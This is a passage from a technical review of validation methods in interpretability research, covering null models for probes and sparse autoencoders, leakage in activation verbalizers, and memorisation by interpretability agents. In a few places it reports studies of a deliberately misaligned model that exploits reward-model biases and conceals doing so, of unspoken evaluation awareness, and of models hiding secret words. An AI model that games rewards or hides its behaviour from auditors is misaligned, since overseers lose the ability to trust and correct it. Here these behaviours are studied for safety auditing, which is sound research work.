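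In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, which would look like a sensible explanation to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

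Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, gave mixed results. After several blocks of the network had been randomised, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. The maps also remained correlated with the original maps when the sign of each pixel's value was ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input image. The background of a handwritten digit is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the map outlines the digit even if the gradient is noise.

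A method can pass or fail the randomisation check depending on how researchers measure similarity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared its maps with those from randomised networks using two measures. Both showed low similarity, though one gave higher values than the other. The paper takes this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

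### Control tasks for probes

Researchers can also randomise the labels. Shuffling them separately for each example, as with the anger probe in the first section, gives a probe nothing that it can carry over to new examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a random task that a probe can carry over, if it can memorise. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. "Walk" might always be an adverb and "the" always a plural noun. A probe can get these right in new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They then defined

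selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. The results for its first layer were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the large MLP could have achieved most of its score by memorising a list of words, although it may not have. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. On a second task, predicting which word another word depends on grammatically, one MLP did better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

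Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, and that this may explain its small lead in accuracy.

The measure soon attracted criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task removes the ambiguity of real language. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never varies. A probe that just looks words up and guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar ones will have an accuracy of

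1 − (share of unfamiliar words) × (error rate of that guess)

If 5% of the words in the test set are unfamiliar and guesses on them are wrong 85% of the time, accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96%. So the control may be easy and unlike the task it is supposed to calibrate.

Another criticism is that control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe itself could learn it. If the score depended on the probe alone, it should be about the same whatever network the activations come from. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this with three probing methods and found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a random model. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations, which fits the difference between ELMo's layers. This means that lower selectivity isn't necessarily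 a defect, since a layer can lose selectivity because it represents words clearly.

One alternative, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), measures how briefly the labels can be encoded given the activations, so a probe that needs a long list of memorised words gets a worse score. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. But the capitals detector would also score better on the real labels than on random ones without detecting anger, so selectivity should count only as a check on memorisation.

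### The randomisation test

A single random network might happen to score unusually high or low, so researchers need several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, turns the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's test accuracy.
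2. Make B null models, for example by drawing new random weights B times.
3. Repeat the same analysis on each one, including training a new probe.
4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null results at least as good) / (B + 1)

With B = 20, the possible results begin like this:

| Null results at least as good | p |
|---|---|
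| 0 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |
| 1 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 |
| 2 | 3/21 ≈ 0.143 |

Twenty null models are the minimum for a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and with only 20, the trained network must beat all of them. With 100, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, about 0.0099.

The added 1s count the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). Without the added 1s, a trained network that beat all 20 null models would get p = 0, which overstates the evidence. The test is valid for any B, and a small B only makes it coarser.

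The paper slightly overstates its case in claiming that no such artefacts can remain when the null models have fully random weights. A threshold of 0.05 still lets through up to one result in 20 when training made no difference. A low p-value also doesn't mean the effect is large. If the null scores are all very close together, a trained network can beat every one of them by a margin too small to matter.

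### Sentiment, grammar and geography

The paper's appendix applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models each. The first two use BERT, an early transformer from Google. For the sentiment task, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive from negative. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer was their performance statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the randomly reinitialised models.

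BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The gap between trained and random networks widened in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. Averaging over the sentence also helps a random network, since the average of fixed token vectors roughly encodes which words are present, and in many reviews a word or two is enough to identify the verdict. But the experiment undermines the use of better-than-chance results as evidence of what BERT has learned.

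The second experiment used parts of speech, with 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers beat the random networks. They did so by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The paper adds that the other layers also contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already available from the token vectors and survives the random layers, so the relevant measure is how much the trained model adds.

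For the third, the researchers trained a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names in pythia-160m, a small open language model. This reproduces part of an earlier study by Gurnee and Tegmark on whether language models learn a map of the world. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains, where 1 is perfect. The null models kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before its first layer, but had random weights in all the layers after them.

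The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, far above chance. Passing them through the random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the final layer. The trained layers gave slightly higher scores than the random ones. In the final layers, the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores, mostly because the null scores vary so little. The trained layers add some information about places, but a large part of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

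### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs train without labels, so they seem less exposed to this problem, but their entries still have to be checked for meaning. Because there are tens of thousands of entries, another language model usually does the checking. A model uses the description of an entry to predict where that entry is active in other texts, and the entry gets a high interpretability score if the predictions are accurate.

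Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

- all weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model's original weights from before training
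- the trained model, with fresh random noise as input in place of each token's vector

The researchers sampled 100 dictionary entries from each SAE. In the largest model, the interpretability curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version with noise as input scored near chance. The noise version keeps all its trained layers, but a word no longer has a fixed vector. A consistent vector for each word therefore seems to matter more for these scores than anything the layers learned. The SAEs' reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

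The result has exceptions. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may differ from board games here because many concepts in language are tied to rare words, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

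They also offer an explanation of how random layers could preserve features. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature vectors plus noise, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the feature vectors and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

Multiplying x = Dz by W changes the feature vectors from D to WD but leaves z the same, so each feature is active on the same texts. An SAE trained on Wx could therefore in principle find the same features as one trained on x. In small simulations, random networks with a nonlinear step also made dense random inputs look sparser, so they may create some of the structure that SAEs find. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects matters more in the random transformers.

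#### What the random features were like

Although the scores were similar, the features differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ, where pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t. An entry that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth.

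In the published examples, features from the random networks were active on "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks". One from a fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which was wrong and made the feature seem more sophisticated than it was. Trained networks have such features too, including one in the first layer that is active on "security". But only trained networks had features that were both active on many different tokens and easy to predict from their descriptions.

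Simple features are easy to describe, so they raise the average score over all entries. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that a high average score isn't evidence of learned features, though they don't claim that SAEs fail to find such features in trained models. They suggest also reporting measures of abstractness. Entropy is only a rough measure of this, since an entry that is active on a random mixture of tokens also has high entropy.

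### Freezing part of the autoencoder

In those experiments the network was random and the SAE was not. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which entries are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary vectors that it adds up to rebuild the activation. They trained SAEs with three restrictions:

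- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary vectors are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** they start random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that decide when each entry is active are random and never change.

The restricted versions scored about as well as ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. If these usual tests measure how well an SAE has learned the network's features, ordinary SAEs should have done much better. Sparse probing measures how well the single best entry predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing swaps entries between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to test whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still connecting it with the French language.

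These numbers come from different restricted versions, and none of the three achieved all of them. The fuller results, for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, are less dramatic:

| | Ordinary | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, best entry | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, best five entries | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
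| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times and compared ordinary and restricted SAEs on a total of three layers across two models. The ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. So it is too strong to say that the restricted SAEs as a group "match" the ordinary ones. The comparisons that weren't significant are also weak evidence of equality, because each version had only three runs.

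A more serious reply is that the restricted SAEs still learn. Interpretability scores depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still train when the decoder is frozen, so a good score is not very surprising. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and only about 30% of the entries then scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let r be an entry's random starting direction and f a real feature at right angles to it. The vector

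0.8r + 0.6f

satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any restricted entry being able to reach a given feature direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is right, but an entry doesn't have to reach a feature exactly to be useful.

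They also tried tighter limits. When an entry must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, its similarity to a feature at right angles to that direction can only reach about 0.31. Causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64, while variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69. This supports their main point, since scores on the tests meant to detect meaningful features barely fell when the learning of such features was restricted.

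The editing results in the other settings are hard to interpret. The score averages two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails the first part completely and passes the second. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version, including the ordinary SAEs, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The restricted SAEs matched the ordinary ones there because hardly any of the edits worked.

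#### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random feature vectors in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with settings that matched the data (3,200 entries, about 20 active at a time) and checked whether each true feature had an entry pointing in nearly the same direction.

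When all features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. TopK allows the same number of active entries for every data point, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

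In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The gap between reconstruction and recovery can be this large because there are so many vectors to choose from. Twenty random directions in 100 dimensions capture about 20% of a typical vector's squared length. The best 20 out of 3,200 can capture far more, even if none of them is a true feature.

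The case for simply using TopK is weaker on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, where restricted TopK SAEs were again competitive with ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's near-perfect recovery as an artefact of the simple artificial data. They may be right, but their evidence can't settle it. If the standard tests are as insensitive as they argue, a TopK SAE that had recovered real features might still score about the same as a restricted one. TopK also recovered features best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs by default, so their result on random transformers doesn't depend on the SAE types that failed here.

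### Choosing a null model

A result that matches a null model is evidence against the metric, or against the argument built on it, but not evidence that the information is absent. If probes reach 80% accuracy on both a trained and a random network, the information is present in both. Similarly, an ordinary SAE may have found real features that its average interpretability score doesn't reflect. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

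Which null model is appropriate depends on the claim:

| What researchers randomise | Question |
|---|---|
| The tag of each word (control task) | Could the probe have memorised the answers? |
| The training labels of the network | Does the explanation depend on the relationship the network learned? |
| All the network's weights | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| The layers, but not the embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
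| The input vectors | Does the result depend on structure in the input? |
| The SAE's encoder or decoder | Does the score depend on what that part of the SAE learned? |

The Dead Salmons paper lists other controls, including partly trained versions of the network and random rotations of the activations. Rotating the activations takes little compute, but it is uninformative for a standard linear probe, which can learn rotated weights to compensate and will score about the same. Rotation is a useful control for claims about individual neurons, because it mixes every neuron with all the others.

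The choice of what to randomise can decide whether a result counts as a finding. In the geography experiment, the null models kept the trained embeddings, so the R² of 0.45 at the start belonged to the baseline. That baseline suits the claim that pythia-160m's layers compute a map of the world, because the layers would have to improve on 0.45. Testing the claim that the model has learned where places are would require randomising the embeddings too, since the model learned them during training. Some or all of the 0.45 might then count as something the model learned.

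## Leakage of the answer into the test

Leakage means that the answer reaches the tool or the test by a route other than the mechanism under study. For example, a probe that predicts where places are, like the one trained on pythia-160m, could score well because the places in its test were already in its training data. The answer may also be in the text given to the tool, or, if the tool is a language model, it may have learned the answer in training. Leakage usually inflates a score, but the answers left in Devbunova's rewritten prompts lowered one.

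### The same countries in training and test

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents which continent a country is in. They insert 50 country names into 20 templates, such as "We flew to ___ last summer", to make 1,000 prompts. They train a probe on 800 prompts chosen at random and test it on the other 200.

If each country's 20 prompts are split at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, a typical country has 16 prompts in the training set and 4 in the test set. A country would be missing from the training set only if all 20 of its prompts landed in the test set, and the chance of that is below 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 95 trillion. So a probe can memorize which continent each country is in, such as Kenya in Africa and Peru in South America, and use this to answer every test prompt. It only needs activations that identify the country, which even a network with random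 weights would supply.

The remedy is to divide the countries instead of the prompts:

| | Random split | Split by country |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 800 prompts, 50 countries | 800 prompts, 40 countries |
| Test set | 200 prompts, nearly all 50 countries | 200 prompts, 10 countries |
| Test countries also in training | Practically all | None |
| Accuracy of a memorised list | 100% | 20% |

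If five continents are equally common, guessing is right 20% of the time. A probe that predicts the continent much more accurately than that for countries it wasn't trained on has found something that countries on the same continent share.

If a probe tends to get a country right in every template or in none, the new test has 10 independent items, not 200. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is then about 14 percentage points, rather than the 3 expected from 200 independent prompts. Researchers can reduce it to about 6 by rotating the split so that each country is in the test set once. They should also keep North and South Korea on the same side of the split, because a probe could otherwise learn "Korea" from one and apply it to the other.

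### Overlap in published probing tests

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) found this kind of overlap in data sets that many probing studies had used. In edge probing, the probe receives the average vector of a word or phrase, without the rest of the sentence, and predicts a label such as "proper noun" or "person". If "Google" is always an organisation in the training data, the probe can label it correctly in the test from memory.

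They checked 17 data sets, removed the test items that a probe could have memorised, and compared the language model BERT with a version with random weights. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes before and after the removal. The "before" figures were calculated from the percentage drops they report.

| Data set | Items open to memorising | Trained BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.1% | 96.5% → 81.6% | 62.1% → 17.4% |
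| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 86.9% | 96.8% → 88.0% | 82.8% → 54.3% |
| Grammatical links (English Web Treebank) | 42.4% | 69.7% → 66.5% | 66.4% → 62.7% |
| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 3.4% | 56.2% → 55.1% | 22.6% → 22.4% |

Removing the overlap increased BERT's lead over the random network on named entities from 14 points to 34. The overlap had helped the random network more than BERT, which hid much of what BERT had learned. A trained network may therefore barely beat a null model because the test set is flawed. This doesn't explain every such case, since the random network stayed close behind BERT on grammatical links even without the overlap.

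Ray Choudhury and Kalra's overlap percentages probably use a looser definition than the one they state. They define an item as open to exact memorising if it occurs in the training data with only one label. Guessing from label frequencies should then solve at least as many items as exact memorising, but by their count it solves only 65% of the OntoNotes items. They may, for example, have counted any item that occurs in training with the right label. The drops also don't measure memorising alone, because the remaining words are rarer and harder.

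### Verbalizers

A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Researchers can ask it questions about the activations, which is much more convenient than training a probe for every concept. But a language model has also learned a great deal about the world, so its answers could come from that knowledge rather than from the activations.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two activation verbalization methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the target model's internals but not by reading the model's input or prompting it.

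**Patchscopes**, from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, needs no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target model:

1. Run the target model on a text, for example one that ends in "the United States".
2. Save the activation of the last token at one layer.
3. Give the verbalizer a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The currency of x is".
4. Overwrite the placeholder's activation with the saved one and let the verbalizer finish the sentence.

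The usual evaluation repeats the last step for every layer of the verbalizer and counts a success if any completion contains the answer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so this allows 32 attempts.

**LIT**, or Latent Interpretation Tuning, comes from Pan and colleagues and does train the verbalizer:

1. Run the target model on many texts and save the activations of all tokens at one layer.
2. Insert them into the first layer of the verbalizer, together with a question.
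3. Fine-tune the verbalizer to produce the known answer.
4. Insert the activations from a new text, ask a new question and read the single answer.

#### Answers from the text alone

Earlier work evaluated both methods on facts such as the currency of the United States. Li and colleagues added a baseline that gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. If the task required privileged information, the baseline should have done worse.

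They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. These are the results for Llama 3, with Patchscopes and LIT averaged over layers 1 to 15:

| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
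| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, LIT did no better than a baseline model without access to the activations, and Patchscopes did much worse. With another model, Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. The reconstructed text worked as well as the original, so the activations still contained enough of the input for a verbalizer to recover the words "United States" and produce the answer "dollar" on its own.

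Equal scores don't prove that LIT worked this way, because it could have reached the same accuracy by reading facts that the target model had retrieved. LIT was also clearly better on the two questions about athletes, which may be because it had extra information or just because its answers were shorter. An answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens, and Li and colleagues note that the untuned baseline tends to be wordy. When both approaches used only layer 15, LIT scored 0.68 on athletes' positions and the reconstructed text scored 0.58, which contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that inversion always wins at that layer.

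Reconstruction from one token was less successful, matching Patchscopes on about half of the questions and falling far behind on athletes and stars. The case is therefore stronger against the benchmark than against either method. A verbalizer can pass the benchmark without privileged information, so passing is not evidence that it has any.

#### When the two models know different things

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country of origin and a favourite food. They fine-tuned the target model, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people. In one version of this data set, PersonaQA, the attributes matched stereotypes associated with the names. In a second version, the attributes were shuffled among the people, and in a third, both the names and the attributes were made up.

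With stereotypical attributes, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. With shuffled attributes, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned. LIT was therefore inferring its answers mostly from the names, although its lead over the baseline looked like evidence that it was extracting the target's knowledge. With made-up attributes, both methods scored zero.

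Patchscopes still scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games in the shuffled version. Li and colleagues attribute this to its many attempts, which is plausible. If each attempt had a 1% chance of naming the right game, at least one of 32 independent attempts would succeed about 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²).

They then fine-tuned the verbalizer on made-up biographies as well, and tried it on a target model that had never seen them. These are averages over the six attributes:

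| Target trained on the biographies | Verbalizer trained on them | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The scores did not visibly depend on whether the target model knew the facts. Li and colleagues say that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero in the last row. This is slightly too strict, because the enlarged data set had at most ten values per attribute, so a verbalizer that had learned the list could guess right at least a tenth of the time. A faithful verbalizer should still have done better in the second row than in the third.

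The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret because the activations may not have contained the attributes at all. A model can store what someone's favourite food is without retrieving it every time it processes their name. A linear probe trained on 160 of the people and tested on 40 others was right only 18–38% of the time, about as often as LIT with the trained verbalizer. Part of the failure may therefore come from the activations rather than the verbalizers.

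### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses facts that the target model has learned but that the verbalizer could not get from the input text or its own training. Invented facts are suitable if they can't be guessed from the names involved. Researchers also have to show that the activations given to the verbalizer contain the fact, because otherwise a failure is uninformative. Any text-only baseline should get the same number of attempts and the same limit on answer length.

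A single comparison can do most of this work. Researchers run the same prompts through the target model before and after it learns the facts, and give both sets of activations to the same verbalizer:

gain from the target's knowledge = accuracy after − accuracy before

The text and the verbalizer's knowledge are the same both times, so they cancel out. In the table above, the gain for the verbalizer that had learned the biographies is 0.24 − 0.27 = −0.03 with LIT and 0.35 − 0.37 = −0.02 with Patchscopes. Li and colleagues propose a related test that needs no fine-tuning. It uses questions that the two models answer differently and checks whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer.

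### Newer verbalizers under these controls

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied to an earlier version of this criticism. They trained verbalizers on about a million examples from several tasks, including predicting the words before or after the activations. They then made their own shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people and gave the target model only the prompt "My name is" followed by a name. They had trained the verbalizer on activations from the original model, never from the fine-tuned one.

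Three open-weight models averaged about 14% with the full training data, against about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the extra training data made no clear difference for it. Many attribute values belonged to only 3–5 people each, so random guessing would be right about 3–5% of the time. These results are decent evidence that some privileged information gets through but most doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the target models themselves were unreliable. They answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but scored near chance on yes/no versions.

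They also tested models that keep a secret. In one set, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the prompts didn't contain the word. The verbalizer named it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another set, the model followed a hidden instruction, and the verbalizer was right 59% of the time, against 52%. This second result is weaker evidence of privileged information because the prompt contained the instruction in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. The claim that none of these secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone is therefore wrong for the second set.

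#### Descriptions without a question

A question can hint at the answer the verbalizer should give. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid this by not asking questions. One language model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

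Quoting the input would be one way to earn that reward. The descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input, but they are under 500 tokens long and the training texts are longer, so they can't reproduce everything. They also contain false statements about the input at a substantial rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all their quantitative evaluations. They use these evaluations only to compare versions of their own tool.

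The audit of a deliberately misaligned model by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also leaves room for leakage. The model, which came from earlier work by Marks and colleagues, was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It learned to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, although its own training data contained none of the documents. However, the autoencoder started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of them.

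This hardly matters to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the model under audit either way, but it does matter for the claim that a particular activation represented the study. Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models, which suggests that the descriptions depend on the activations and aren't pure recall. A more direct check would be to feed activations from the original Haiku into the same autoencoder.

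The same ambiguity affects their measurements of evaluation awareness. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned it in its output. Some descriptions named the benchmark, which a verbalizer might recognise from the question's wording. Steering provides a partial control. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness increased the measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. This shows that the descriptions are sensitive to the activations, but not that the unsteered activations contained the belief that the model was being evaluated, because the autoencoder may have been describing the added vector.

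#### Reconstructing the input on purpose

Two other papers mainly measure how well their verbalizers recover the input. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reads activations from a different model through a trained adapter and doesn't see the source text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first reconstructs the text from an activation, without any question, and then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. Readers can inspect the reconstructed text to see whether an error arose during reconstruction or during answering.

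This second method scored 0.61 on questions about the source texts with Llama-3.1-8B, while the best competitor scored 0.49. But Qwen3-32B both graded the test and supplied the rewards in training, so the reconstructions may have adapted to the grader. Over that training, the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. The method also scored higher than its competitors when GPT-4.1-mini graded smaller tests on unfamiliar kinds of text. Even a perfect score would show only that the activation preserves the text, not that it contains privileged information, which by definition goes beyond the text.

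### Agents that remember the literature

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses experiments, runs them and interprets the results. One way to evaluate an agent is to test whether it can reproduce a published finding, but the publication may have been in its training data.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits from earlier papers. For each component, the agent could view attention patterns, patch activations and project intermediate activations onto the vocabulary. It then described what the component does, and Claude grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5 matched the descriptions with the published ones.

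The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. But a version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well.

The best-known of the six circuits is for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe this circuit without running any experiments, it listed the groups of attention heads by layer and number and gave their functions. It mistakenly put one head in two groups, but its answer contained most of what the agent was supposed to discover. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

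This wasn't obvious from the agent's ordinary work. Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms. Its reproduction was also imperfect, which a reader could easily have taken as a sign of honest work.

Haklay and colleagues confirmed recall only for this circuit. For other circuits, Claude could guess much of the answer from the task alone, including a high-level algorithm for tracking which object is in which box. The scoring makes guessing easier, because the judge picks from a short list of published descriptions. One circuit has only two groups, so a random match would be right half the time.

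#### Testing memory against evidence

To find out whether the agent used its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly permuted ones:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × permuted result

An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well at every noise level α. Claude's performance barely changed at lower noise levels but dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7, which supports the conclusion that memory alone can't explain its success. The results at lower noise levels are ambiguous, because Claude may have fallen back on memory or recovered the pattern from the noisy data.

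The drop also doesn't show that Claude used the good evidence without drawing on its memory, since it may have combined the two. Swapping the labels would separate them better, because memory and evidence would lead to different descriptions if the agent received the results for one head under the number of another. Researchers could also use circuits found after the model's training data ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a similar precaution in their audit by choosing Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the misaligned model.

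Published answers can be wrong, and an agent that remembers a wrong answer would get credit for repeating it. One attention head in Pythia-160M had been labeled a "previous-token head" in published work, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

They therefore tried an evaluation that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. A good grouping puts heads together when swapping them has little effect, and a standard clustering score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. For indirect object identification, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups −0.28. On four of the five tasks tested, groupings with better scores agreed more closely with the published groups, but the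 fifth showed no clear relationship. The score measures only how well the heads are grouped, not whether the descriptions are right, and an agent that had memorised a correct grouping would still score well.

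## Selection of examples, layers and circuits

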